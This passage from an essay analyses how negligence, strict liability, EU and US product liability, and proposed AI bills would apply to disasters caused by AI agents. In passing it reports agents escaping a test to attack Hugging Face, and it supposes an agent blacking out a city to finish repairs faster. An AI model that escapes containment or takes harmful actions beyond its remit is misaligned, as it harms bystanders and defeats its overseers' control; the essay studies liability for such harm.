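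Another remedy is to make the activity more expensive by demanding more care than would otherwise be efficient. If courts required the second precaution, safety would cost the developer $72 million, so the developer would cancel the $70 million deployment. But developers of every more valuable deployment would then have to spend $12 million to prevent $10 million of harm.

Strict liability, by contrast, can leave victims with too little reason to avoid risky places and activities. A pedestrian who expects full compensation has less reason to walk somewhere safer. Shavell proved that a liability rule cannot lead both sides to choose the right level of activity if it depends only on the harm and on how careful each side was. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to make that choice, but liability can only move the loss from one side to the other. The choice of rule therefore depends on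 whose activity is more important to control.

With AI agents, this consideration favours strict liability, because most of the strangers at risk are doing ordinary things, such as keeping money in a bank or using electricity, and society gains little if they stop. Shavell gives a similar explanation for why the law already imposes strict liability for some unusually dangerous activities. Courts generally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, a limit he criticises in his later article *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018).

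### When courts misjudge reasonable care

A court applying strict liability has to establish what harm the agent caused. Under negligence, it must also determine what the company did and what the company should have done. Courts will have to settle on an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems, as Buiten (2023) notes in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, and they do not have decades of accident records to base it on.

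If the standard is too low, companies will take only the precautions it requires. Suppose no developer buys the $60 million precaution, and a court treats this as evidence that going without it is reasonable. Each developer then saves $60 million a year and leaves $80 million of preventable expected harm to others. Hand was willing to rely on custom to determine whether a barge needed an attendant at night, but harbour customs had developed over generations, while AI developers are still creating theirs.

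A standard that is too high wastes money only if meeting it costs the developer less than accepting liability. In the worked example, a developer that takes only the first precaution and pays for every remaining accident has a total cost of $80 million. If courts demand precautions that cost more than that, the developer will ignore the standard and accept liability, which, as Shavell's 1980 article notes, makes it in effect strictly liable.

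Companies may also not know in advance what standard of care a court will apply. Calfee and Craswell find that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care or too much. A company has less reason to be careful if it might escape liability despite being careless. But extra care also improves its chances in court, so it may take even wasteful precautions.

Suppose the developer thinks a court would hold it liable 70 percent of the time without the first precaution and 60 percent of the time with it. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $70 million a year in damages. With it, the developer expects to pay $72 million, of which $60 million is for the precaution and $12 million is for damages, so it does nothing. Now suppose the developer has bought the first precaution and still faces a 70 percent chance of liability, but the second would reduce this to 10 percent. The second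 precaution costs $12 million and reduces expected damages from $14 million to $1 million, so the developer buys it, even though it prevents only $10 million of harm.

Whether companies are more likely to take too little care or too much depends on how much an extra precaution improves their chances in court. When standards are very vague, it may improve them only slightly, so too little care seems the greater danger in the early years of AI agents. Too much care becomes more plausible after a few judgments, when companies know roughly what courts expect. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *AI Agents & Liability* that existing technical research can help identify foreseeable harms and reasonable steps for developers. That could reduce the uncertainty before a disaster leads to the first large court case.

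Courts also have trouble observing some precautions. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A court can estimate the driver's speed but is unlikely to be able to determine how often the driver checked the mirror, so a negligence rule gives the driver no legal reason to check it more often. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to do so, because the driver pays for accidents caused by poor attention.

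Many of an AI developer's precautions, like a driver's glances in the rear-view mirror, are hard for a court to verify. A court can check whether a company ran a safety test, but it will struggle to judge how closely the staff read the results or whether they followed up a strange one. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of an early warning. Good internal communication might prevent a disaster, but it is much harder to prove in court than a written safety policy. Under negligence, a company that cares only about its legal bills will therefore spend too much of its safety budget on what it can document.

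For certain risks, some European countries compromise by presuming that the defendant was at fault unless it proves otherwise. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) lists building owners and people who carry out dangerous activities among the examples. If the same presumption applied to AI agents, the company that holds the records would bear the risk of missing evidence. Courts would still have to decide how much care is reasonable, and a company that proved it had taken that care would still have no reason to limit its activity.

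### Who has a reason to learn more

The model assumes the available precautions are known, but much of the work of making a new technology safe is discovering them. Shavell, following the legal scholar Richard Posner, observed in his 1980 article that companies will invest too little in safety research under a negligence rule if courts don't count that research as part of reasonable care.

Suppose research could reveal a free technique that halves the risk remaining after the first precaution. A strictly liable developer would save $10 million a year by using it, so it has reason to pay for the research. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it would save nothing. It may even prefer not to do the research, since a discovery could raise the standard that courts expect of it. For very rare disasters, this weak incentive to do research may be a more serious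 flaw in negligence than its failure to discourage excessive activity, because companies cannot learn which precautions work by waiting for accidents.

Negligence cases can also reveal useful information, because a court has to examine what a company knew and did to decide whether it was careful. When the trial is public, other developers can learn from the company's mistakes. Strict liability gives the parties less to argue about. In a 2005 survey, Shavell expects it to produce more claims than negligence, but ones that cost less and settle more easily. Disasters that may not happen for decades, however, would produce few trials to learn from under either rule.

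Neither rule gives a company much reason to pay for research that mainly makes its competitors' systems safer. Strict liability makes a company pay for accidents its own agents cause, but does not reward it for preventing accidents caused by other companies' agents. Trout (2025) cites these spillovers and the large upfront cost of safety research as reasons to expect too little of it from leading AI developers.

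### The case for negligence

The argument about activity levels includes the harm that developers do not pay for but omits the benefits that go to others. A new agent may be worth far more to some customers than they pay for it, and other companies may copy its best ideas. Suppose the deployment worth $70 million a year to its developer also brings other people $30 million a year in benefits. Society now gains $20 million a year, but the developer would still lose $10 million under strict liability and would cancel the deployment. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead. Society would break even if the benefits to others were $10 million.

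This is the best economic reason for not making developers pay for every accident, and it has influenced even supporters of strict liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) favours strict liability for catastrophic AI accidents but proposes limiting the amount, partly because of AI's potential benefits to others. Trout also doubts that liability much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only reduce their activity.

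The negligence rule, though, is a badly targeted subsidy for innovation. The developer in the example saves $20 million a year because it doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains after reasonable care. A developer with ten times as much remaining harm would receive ten times the subsidy, even if its product were less useful. Grants or tax credits could reward a product's benefits more directly, but governments would have to identify those benefits and agree to pay for them. The innovation argument is therefore most convincing for useful products whose remaining risk is small.

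Strict liability could also discourage a switch to safer technology if it applied only to AI. For example, a service run by people might cost $65 million a year and cause $30 million of expected harm despite reasonable care, while an agent could provide the same service for $60 million with $20 million of expected harm. The agent is better for society because its total cost is $80 million rather than $95 million. But if the human service is liable only for negligence while the agent's developer is strictly liable, the human service costs its provider $65 million and the agent costs $80 million. Applying the same rule to both would remove the distortion. This objection is weaker for disasters that human workers could not cause, such as thousands of copies of an agent failing at once.

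The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular new technology tend to discourage experiments and protect established companies, and that general principles of tort law can deal with AI as they dealt with earlier inventions. This is a reason to be wary of a special AI liability statute, but less clearly a reason to prefer negligence, since general tort law also includes strict liability. Trout (2024) accepts that liability would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, but notes that some scholars expect a few companies to dominate it anyway.

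### Care by deployers, users and victims

Deployers, users and potential victims can also help prevent harm. A deployer can restrict what an agent may access, a user can check its work, and a potential victim can secure its own computers. A rule that makes the developer pay for all the harm could lead all three to take less care.

Shavell's 2002 work uses the example of an accident that would cost 100. If nobody takes care, its probability is 15 percent. If the injurer spends 3 on care, the probability falls to 10 percent, and if the victim also spends 2, it falls to 6 percent. The total cost, meaning spending on care plus expected accident losses, is lowest when both take care, at 11. Under plain strict liability, victims take no care because they expect full compensation, so the total is 13. The law can correct this by refusing compensation to careless victims. Under negligence, victims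 have a reason to be careful because they bear the loss whenever the injurer has taken reasonable care.

How much this matters for AI depends on how much control people other than the developer still have. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz argue that autonomous systems move control from users to producers, which may justify giving producers more of the responsibility. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* predicts that AI systems will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, and concludes that the law must still encourage the other people involved to take care. The two positions are compatible, since a deployer may have little influence over how an agent reasons but complete control over whether it can access the company's bank account.

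Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both were careless, the law can divide the loss in several ways. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays. Parisi explains in *Liability or no liability?* that this applies even if the robot had no defect.

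In the model, operators and victims take care to avoid having to pay. The manufacturer then bears the remaining losses, so it invests in making the robot safer and includes its expected liability in the price. The higher price discourages operators from using robots for jobs that are not worth the risk. The rule therefore addresses several weaknesses of negligence while still giving operators and victims a reason to be careful.

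The model treats safety research as a durable precaution, which a manufacturer pays for once and which protects every robot it sells. If r is spending on research, the expected loss is K/r, where K is proportional to how much the robots are used. The total cost, K/r + r, is lowest when r equals the square root of K, so four times as much use justifies twice as much research. The formula is a simplification, but the idea fits AI agents well because one improvement to a model can protect every business that uses it.

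Residual liability can fail to encourage precautions against very large losses because, in the model, the manufacturer pays nothing if the operator was careless. Suppose a deployer worth $500 million could spend $5 million a year to restrict an agent's access, and the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The deployer cannot lose more than it owns, so it expects to lose only $500,000 a year and does not restrict access. The developer knows that a careless deployer will be held liable instead, so it has no reason to pay for its own $60 million precaution. Making the developer jointly liable with a careless deployer would restore that reason, but would also make it liable for more of its customers' mistakes.

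The rule also requires courts to decide how careful operators and victims should have been, and courts can get this wrong. Guerra and colleagues exclude robots that operate without any human control, because the operator's care then no longer matters. They contrast their rule with Shavell's proposal for automated vehicles, under which strictly liable parties would pay damages to the state instead of to victims. Victims would then still have a reason to avoid accidents, but Guerra and colleagues object that victims would have little reason to sue.

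## Liability for defective products

Many countries already have a rule that falls between negligence and strict liability. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care and never dealt with the injured person. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one glass bottle in a million, and the maker is liable for it however careful its quality control was. A design defect is present in every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they could have avoided if warned. In many states, to prove a design defect, the claimant must describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger at an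 acceptable cost. This test is close to the Hand formula, except that the court judges the product instead of the maker's behaviour.

In the worked example, an agent without the first precaution would have a design defect, but an agent without the second would not, because the second costs more than the harm it prevents. A developer that takes only the first precaution therefore pays nothing for the disasters that still happen, as under negligence.

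### Whether an AI agent is a product

An agent that schedules repairs for a power company could black out a city by disconnecting a substation at the wrong moment. A resident might fall on a dark staircase and break a hip, and a bakery might lose a week of sales. Even if neither had ever bought anything from the agent's developer, that would not rule out a product claim, because bystanders as well as buyers can bring one. But they would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product.

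American product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a murdered man sued over a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey courts used when deciding whom to release before trial. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under the state's law, partly because it supplied information and recommendations rather than anything tangible.

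A federal court in Florida was more receptive in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. The court let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. But the ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

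In three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, told the court that constitutional protection for free speech does not shield the company. Courts should find these defenses less persuasive when an agent has acted rather than spoken, because an action such as disconnecting a substation expresses no idea. A developer might still argue that it sells a service and not a product.

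The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products (2024) defines software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. According to its recitals, or introductory notes, software includes AI systems, even those that customers reach only through the cloud, and courts should treat an AI provider as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

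If a model developer supplies a defective component and another company builds the agent around it, victims can collect the whole loss from either company. A deployer that substantially modifies an agent outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service also becomes liable as a manufacturer.

However, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service in the EU. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so OpenAI could probably use this defence if the same thing happened after the directive took effect. This is a serious gap, because developers test powerful new agents before selling them, sometimes without the safeguards included in the versions they sell.

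### Showing that the agent was defective

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that American courts would usually treat an AI system's harmful output as a design defect, because it comes from training and not from a faulty part. The injured resident would need to propose an alternative design. She could not say which of the model's billions of internal numbers should have been different, but she could point to choices that engineers made around the model. For example, they could have required the agent to get approval before disconnecting a substation, or prevented it from disconnecting one at all.

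Under the European Union's test, an injured person would not need to describe an alternative design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so a developer cannot escape liability by listing every possible danger in its instructions. According to the law's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

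This test could bring product liability close to strict liability for disasters. People would reasonably expect an agent not to black out a city, even if nobody knew how to build a safer one. But the public accepts some deaths from cars and medicines, and a court might likewise accept occasional failures by useful agents.

A defect may also appear after the sale. UIC Law Library gives the example of a chatbot that is safe at launch and becomes harmful after taking in new data. Traditionally, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The European Union removes that defence for defects that come from updates, machine learning or a failure to supply necessary security updates, as long as the software is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control while it can supply updates, so a developer that runs an agent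 on its own servers would rarely lose control. However, the manufacturer is not liable for the lack of a safety update that a customer failed to install.

Manufacturers have another defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. They must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. How much this protects a developer depends on how broadly courts define the defect. Agents are already well known to sometimes pursue a goal by harmful means, but a developer might show that nobody could have found the particular flaw behind the blackout. The defence is most likely to succeed for the first disaster of a new kind, which is where the incentive to do safety research matters most. EU countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may remove it for specific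 types of product if the public interest justifies it.

Claimants often have more trouble with evidence than with the definition of a defect, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Once a European claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a bottle explodes in normal use. A product without legally required logs breaks such a safety rule, so a developer cannot benefit from leaving them out. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

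### Connecting the defect to the harm

The claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury. Under the directive, the court presumes this if the defect typically causes that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The recitals mention claims that would otherwise require someone to explain how an AI system works internally.

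American claimants usually have to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice law. If a doctor's mistake may have cost a patient the chance of recovery, some courts award damages equal to the total harm multiplied by the probability that the mistake caused it.

For rare disasters, this rule would give developers a reason to take precautions that help only some of the time. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and would prevent 40 percent of the $100 billion disasters in the worked example, reducing expected harm by $40 million a year. Under the usual rule, a developer that skips it can argue that any disaster would probably have happened anyway, and pays nothing. If the developer had to pay 40 percent of the loss, it would expect to pay $40 million a year, so it would take the precaution.

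### The AI LEAD Act

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would do more than new rules to make AI safer. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt whether existing product liability and cybersecurity laws are strong enough, and that there are few precedents for who pays when rogue agents cause harm.

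U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a federal product liability law for AI. The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. It would also make them strictly liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if they had taken all possible care. The bill counts a system's "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of its design, so a developer could not argue that they were separate from the product.

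A claimant alleging careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill does not define a defect for the strict liability claim, and it is unclear whether the same requirement would apply. If it did, strict liability would add little in design cases.

Under the bill, deployers would be liable like developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Many deployers would be too small to pay much of the developer's debt after a very large disaster, but the threat of liability would give businesses a reason to check whether their AI supplier could pay for an accident. The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract and require foreign developers to appoint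 a US representative who can receive lawsuits.

National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises two objections to the proposed law. It would apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it, which may be unfair, and courts may struggle to determine whether a system that keeps learning was defective when it was sold. The European rules deal with the second problem better because they extend the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale.

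The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it in September 2025, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since drafted a narrower proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

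### Harm without an identifiable defect

Herbosch argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that existing law needs to be adjusted rather than replaced. Developers choose the training data and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. They can also spread the cost through their prices. Users should be responsible when they understand a danger and ignore it, like a doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis.

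His main proposed adjustment is to treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, making the developer liable even if it was not at fault. This would help victims when investigators can trace the harm to bad data. But courts can identify a manufacturing defect such as a cracked bottle by comparing the product with its maker's design, and no comparable design specifies what a dataset with billions of documents should contain. Courts would therefore have to decide how good the data should have been, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

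An agent can also cause harm even when its data, design and testing were as good as anyone could have made them. Herbosch acknowledges that harm may come from the inherent flaws of a system that otherwise performs well. In the worked example, a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of disaster remains after the first precaution, and a claimant would find no reasonable alternative design that removes it.

Courts can sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself. Under the AI LEAD Act, they could do so without proof of a specific flaw if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from other causes. This inference works for exploding bottles because people know from long experience that defects usually cause such explosions, but nobody has comparable experience of AI agents blacking out cities. The agent in the example may even have been working well in a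 narrow sense, if disconnecting the substation was the fastest way to finish its repairs.

The objection is therefore more persuasive for unprecedented disasters than for ordinary accidents. Herbosch limits his argument to today's agents and accepts that rapid progress may require more fundamental reform. One possible reform is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, under which victims would not need to prove a defect.

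### Which losses victims can recover

According to Roll Call, Hawley told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that AI agents are products, and gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank so that customers cannot get their money. Product liability deals much better with the hospital example because patients suffer physical injuries, while the bank's customers may suffer only pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any injury or damage to their property.

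The European Union's directive compensates only individuals. They can recover for death, injury, property damage and the destruction of data, and for financial losses that result from these, such as wages lost while in hospital. The directive does not cover property used only for work, data used even partly for work, or pure economic loss. The resident with the broken hip could therefore claim under it, but the bakery could not.

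American courts also usually reject claims by strangers for pure economic loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019, even assuming the company had been negligent. One reason is that economic losses spread without obvious limit, for example from a bakery to its flour supplier and then to the supplier's landlord.

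The AI LEAD Act defines harm to include financial injury, so it could cover much more. The bill refers to harm to businesses, but its section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers, so a court might conclude that companies cannot sue under it.

The table divides the $100 billion loss in the worked example into illustrative parts. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

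| Part of the loss | Amount | EU directive | Usual American rules | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries and damage to homes and belongings | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to business equipment | 20 | No | Yes | Only if businesses can sue |
| Individuals' financial losses alone | 20 | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Businesses' financial losses alone | 50 | No | Usually no | Only if businesses can sue |
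| Total that victims can recover | 100 | 10 | 30 | 30, or 100 if businesses can sue |

Assume that the developer could pay any award, and that courts would find its agent defective only if the developer skipped the $60 million precaution. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected damages by $10 million a year under the directive and $30 million under the usual American rules, so the developer would not buy it in either case. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would buy the precaution if businesses could sue, because it would then save $100 million. If businesses could not sue, the precaution would save only $30 million and the developer would decline it.

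Changing the burden of proof would not fix this, because even a developer certain to lose in court would pay only for the recoverable part of the loss. Product liability therefore gives developers more reason to prevent agents from injuring people than to prevent them from disabling payment systems or destroying company data, even when the total loss is the same.

Victims in Europe can still bring negligence claims under national law for losses that the directive excludes. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. A claimant who proved that a company was at fault, and that the fault had probably influenced what the AI system did, could have relied on a presumption that the fault caused the system's behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the product liability directive,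 the proposal would have covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, for any type of loss that national law already recognised.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. The bakery would therefore have to prove fault and causation under its own country's rules. In Germany, proving both would usually not be enough, because negligence law there generally does not compensate strangers for pure economic loss.

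## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

If a construction company blasts rock with dynamite and a fragment hits a passer-by, the company must pay for the injury even if it took great care and the dynamite had no defect. The owner of a pet tiger is similarly liable if it bites a neighbour. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems in the same way. A developer would then pay for a disaster even if nobody could have found the flaw that led to it.

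### The legal test

American courts often rely on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law published by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the newest version, the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The Second Restatement, from 1977, lists six factors for a court to weigh, including how common the activity is and how valuable it is to the community. Ramakrishnan points out that common usage rules out strict liability under the Third Restatement but only counts against it under the Second.

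The doctrine covers only harm that comes from the unusual danger. A blasting company is strictly liable for harm from flying rock, but not if its truck hits a cyclist on the way to the site.

The restriction to physical harm seriously limits strict liability for AI agents. If victims in the worked example could recover only the $30 billion that the usual American rules allow, the $60 million precaution would save a strictly liable developer only $24 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would not take it.

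### Whether careful development leaves a significant risk

Weil expects this to be the contested part of the test, and accepts that applying the doctrine to AI would extend it significantly. His main argument is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer can follow the best available practice and still release something dangerous. Claimants would also cite a statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

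Accidents so far provide only limited evidence that testing AI agents is dangerous even when done carefully. The intrusion on Hugging Face shows that agents can escape a test and attack an unrelated company, but OpenAI had left out some safeguards and missed earlier warnings, so the incident suggests only that careless testing is dangerous.

The test also sets no numerical threshold for a "highly significant" risk. The 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of disaster that remains after the first precaution seems small compared with the dangers of blasting, but the loss would be far larger. A court would have to decide whether that risk is highly significant without a record of past disasters to check the estimate against.

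Misuse is harder to fit into the test, because the risk must remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a power grid, the developer can argue that the danger came from the criminal. Courts have accepted similar arguments about guns. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. An agent that causes severe harm while following harmless instructions fits the doctrine better.

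### Training, release or use

Whether the activity is common depends on how a court describes it. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Weil concludes that training and deploying these models is clearly not in common usage, at least with current technology.

The official comments to the Third Restatement treat supplying electricity as a common activity even where a single company does it, because its wires reach most homes. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue against strict liability for a model that most offices use. A court might still find training uncommon if it separated training from the service that customers receive, but Ramakrishnan expects more developers, including foreign ones, to learn to build dangerous capabilities.

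The choice of activity also determines who pays. If the dangerous activity is using an agent, the deployer is strictly liable, and many deployers could pay only a tiny part of a $100 billion loss. If it is releasing a model, claimants could sue the developer, but courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous goods. Strict liability for dynamite, for example, falls on the company that uses it rather than the company that sold it.

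A developer that tests an agent in its own laboratory, however, is using the agent as well as making it. An escape like the one at OpenAI resembles a tiger escaping its owner's cage, so the doctrine fits it better than it fits most harm from commercial products. This is useful because product liability may not cover agents that a company has never placed on the market. A developer that runs an agent for customers on its own servers is between a user and a seller, since it can watch what the agent does and stop it. A developer that publishes a model for others to run has the least control and looks most like a seller, so the common-law rule would probably treat it most leniently.

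### Whether negligence already covers the problem

Weil argues for strict liability partly because he thinks courts in negligence cases are unlikely to ask whether a company should have released a model, just as they are unlikely to ask whether a driver needed to make a trip. He gives the example of a developer that completes all the standard tests and releases a model, after which someone bypasses its safeguards to run a massive scam. He thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

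Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, the British judge Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2014, holding that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

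This answer works well for reckless releases but less well for close calls, such as the earlier example of a deployment that is worth $70 million a year and costs society $80 million, including the precaution. To find that release careless, a jury would need to estimate its value and remaining risk accurately enough to detect a $10 million difference. A strictly liable developer would make that calculation itself, with better information than the jury has.

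Weil also argues that negligence makes causation too hard to prove. A victim may be able to show that a developer skipped a safety test, but not that the test would have revealed the fault and prevented the injury. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that American courts often relax the causation requirement in negligence cases when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type happens, a court may infer that the act caused it.

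The two rules may also affect what developers choose to find out. One commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post prompted by the Hugging Face incident, argues that negligence discourages companies from looking for dangers, because a company that investigates a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan agrees that the threat of lawsuits can discourage testing, but doubts that strict liability would help much, because proof that a company knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that a model can cause a certain kind of harm would also cost the company more, since victims would no longer have to prove that it was careless. His argument is persuasive for tests that only document a danger, but less so for tests that help a developer remove one, because a strictly liable developer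 saves money whenever it prevents an accident.

### Useful answers and dangerous capabilities

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability for all misuse of AI models would be absurd, and he thinks virtually all courts would reject it. In his example, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner later breaks into a digital wallet and steals its contents. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft but receive only part of the value that the lessons have for thousands of other people.

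He extends the point to a model's individual answers. A developer must decide how readily its model will answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the model refuse such questions far too often. Supporters of strict liability, including Weil and Shavell, would use subsidies to reward benefits to others. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision, because it would receive the money whether or not the model answered. To affect that decision, the subsidy would have to depend on particular kinds of answers, and no government is likely to manage that well.

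Strict liability could instead apply only to unusual dangers. The Institute for Law & AI argues for it at least where harm results from the inherent danger of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. This would exclude the programming lessons, but the line would be hard to draw. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find weaknesses in complex code, and one that can find them only in simple code. The risk declines gradually from the first to the third, and the second could be very useful to people defending computers. He concludes that a court could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, as it would in a negligence case.

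### Proposed laws

A legislature could settle many of these disputes by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 for American states to adopt. The bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), covers the development, training and release of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Their developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and could not argue in their defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

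The bill counts harm as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. Property damage also adds up over 12 months. The bill sets no numerical threshold for infrastructure disruption, so courts would have to decide how long a blackout must last to count.

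If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the whole loss from any of them. That developer could then recover part of it from the others, according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill does not state whether victims can recover purely financial losses. If courts applied the usual limits on such claims, the developer in the worked example would still have too little reason to take the precaution.

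Representative Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would apply nationally. Her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, so its terms may change before she introduces it. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This standard is stricter than the Hawley–Murphy bill's test of reasonable safeguards.

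An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do nearly the opposite of the model bill. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect developers from liability for the largest harms if they published safety and transparency reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. In the worked example, a developer that met these conditions would pay nothing after the disaster. It would have a financial reason to buy the precaution only if a court might find it reckless not to.

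A California law on safety and transparency already defines catastrophic risk, and Counsel Stack reproduces the definition. The three texts use similar thresholds for very different purposes.

| | Model bill | Illinois SB 3444 | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect above the threshold | Strict liability | Protection from liability, on conditions | Duties to plan for and disclose the risk |
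| Deaths and serious injuries | 100 deaths or 500 injuries | 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |

### Incentives around the thresholds

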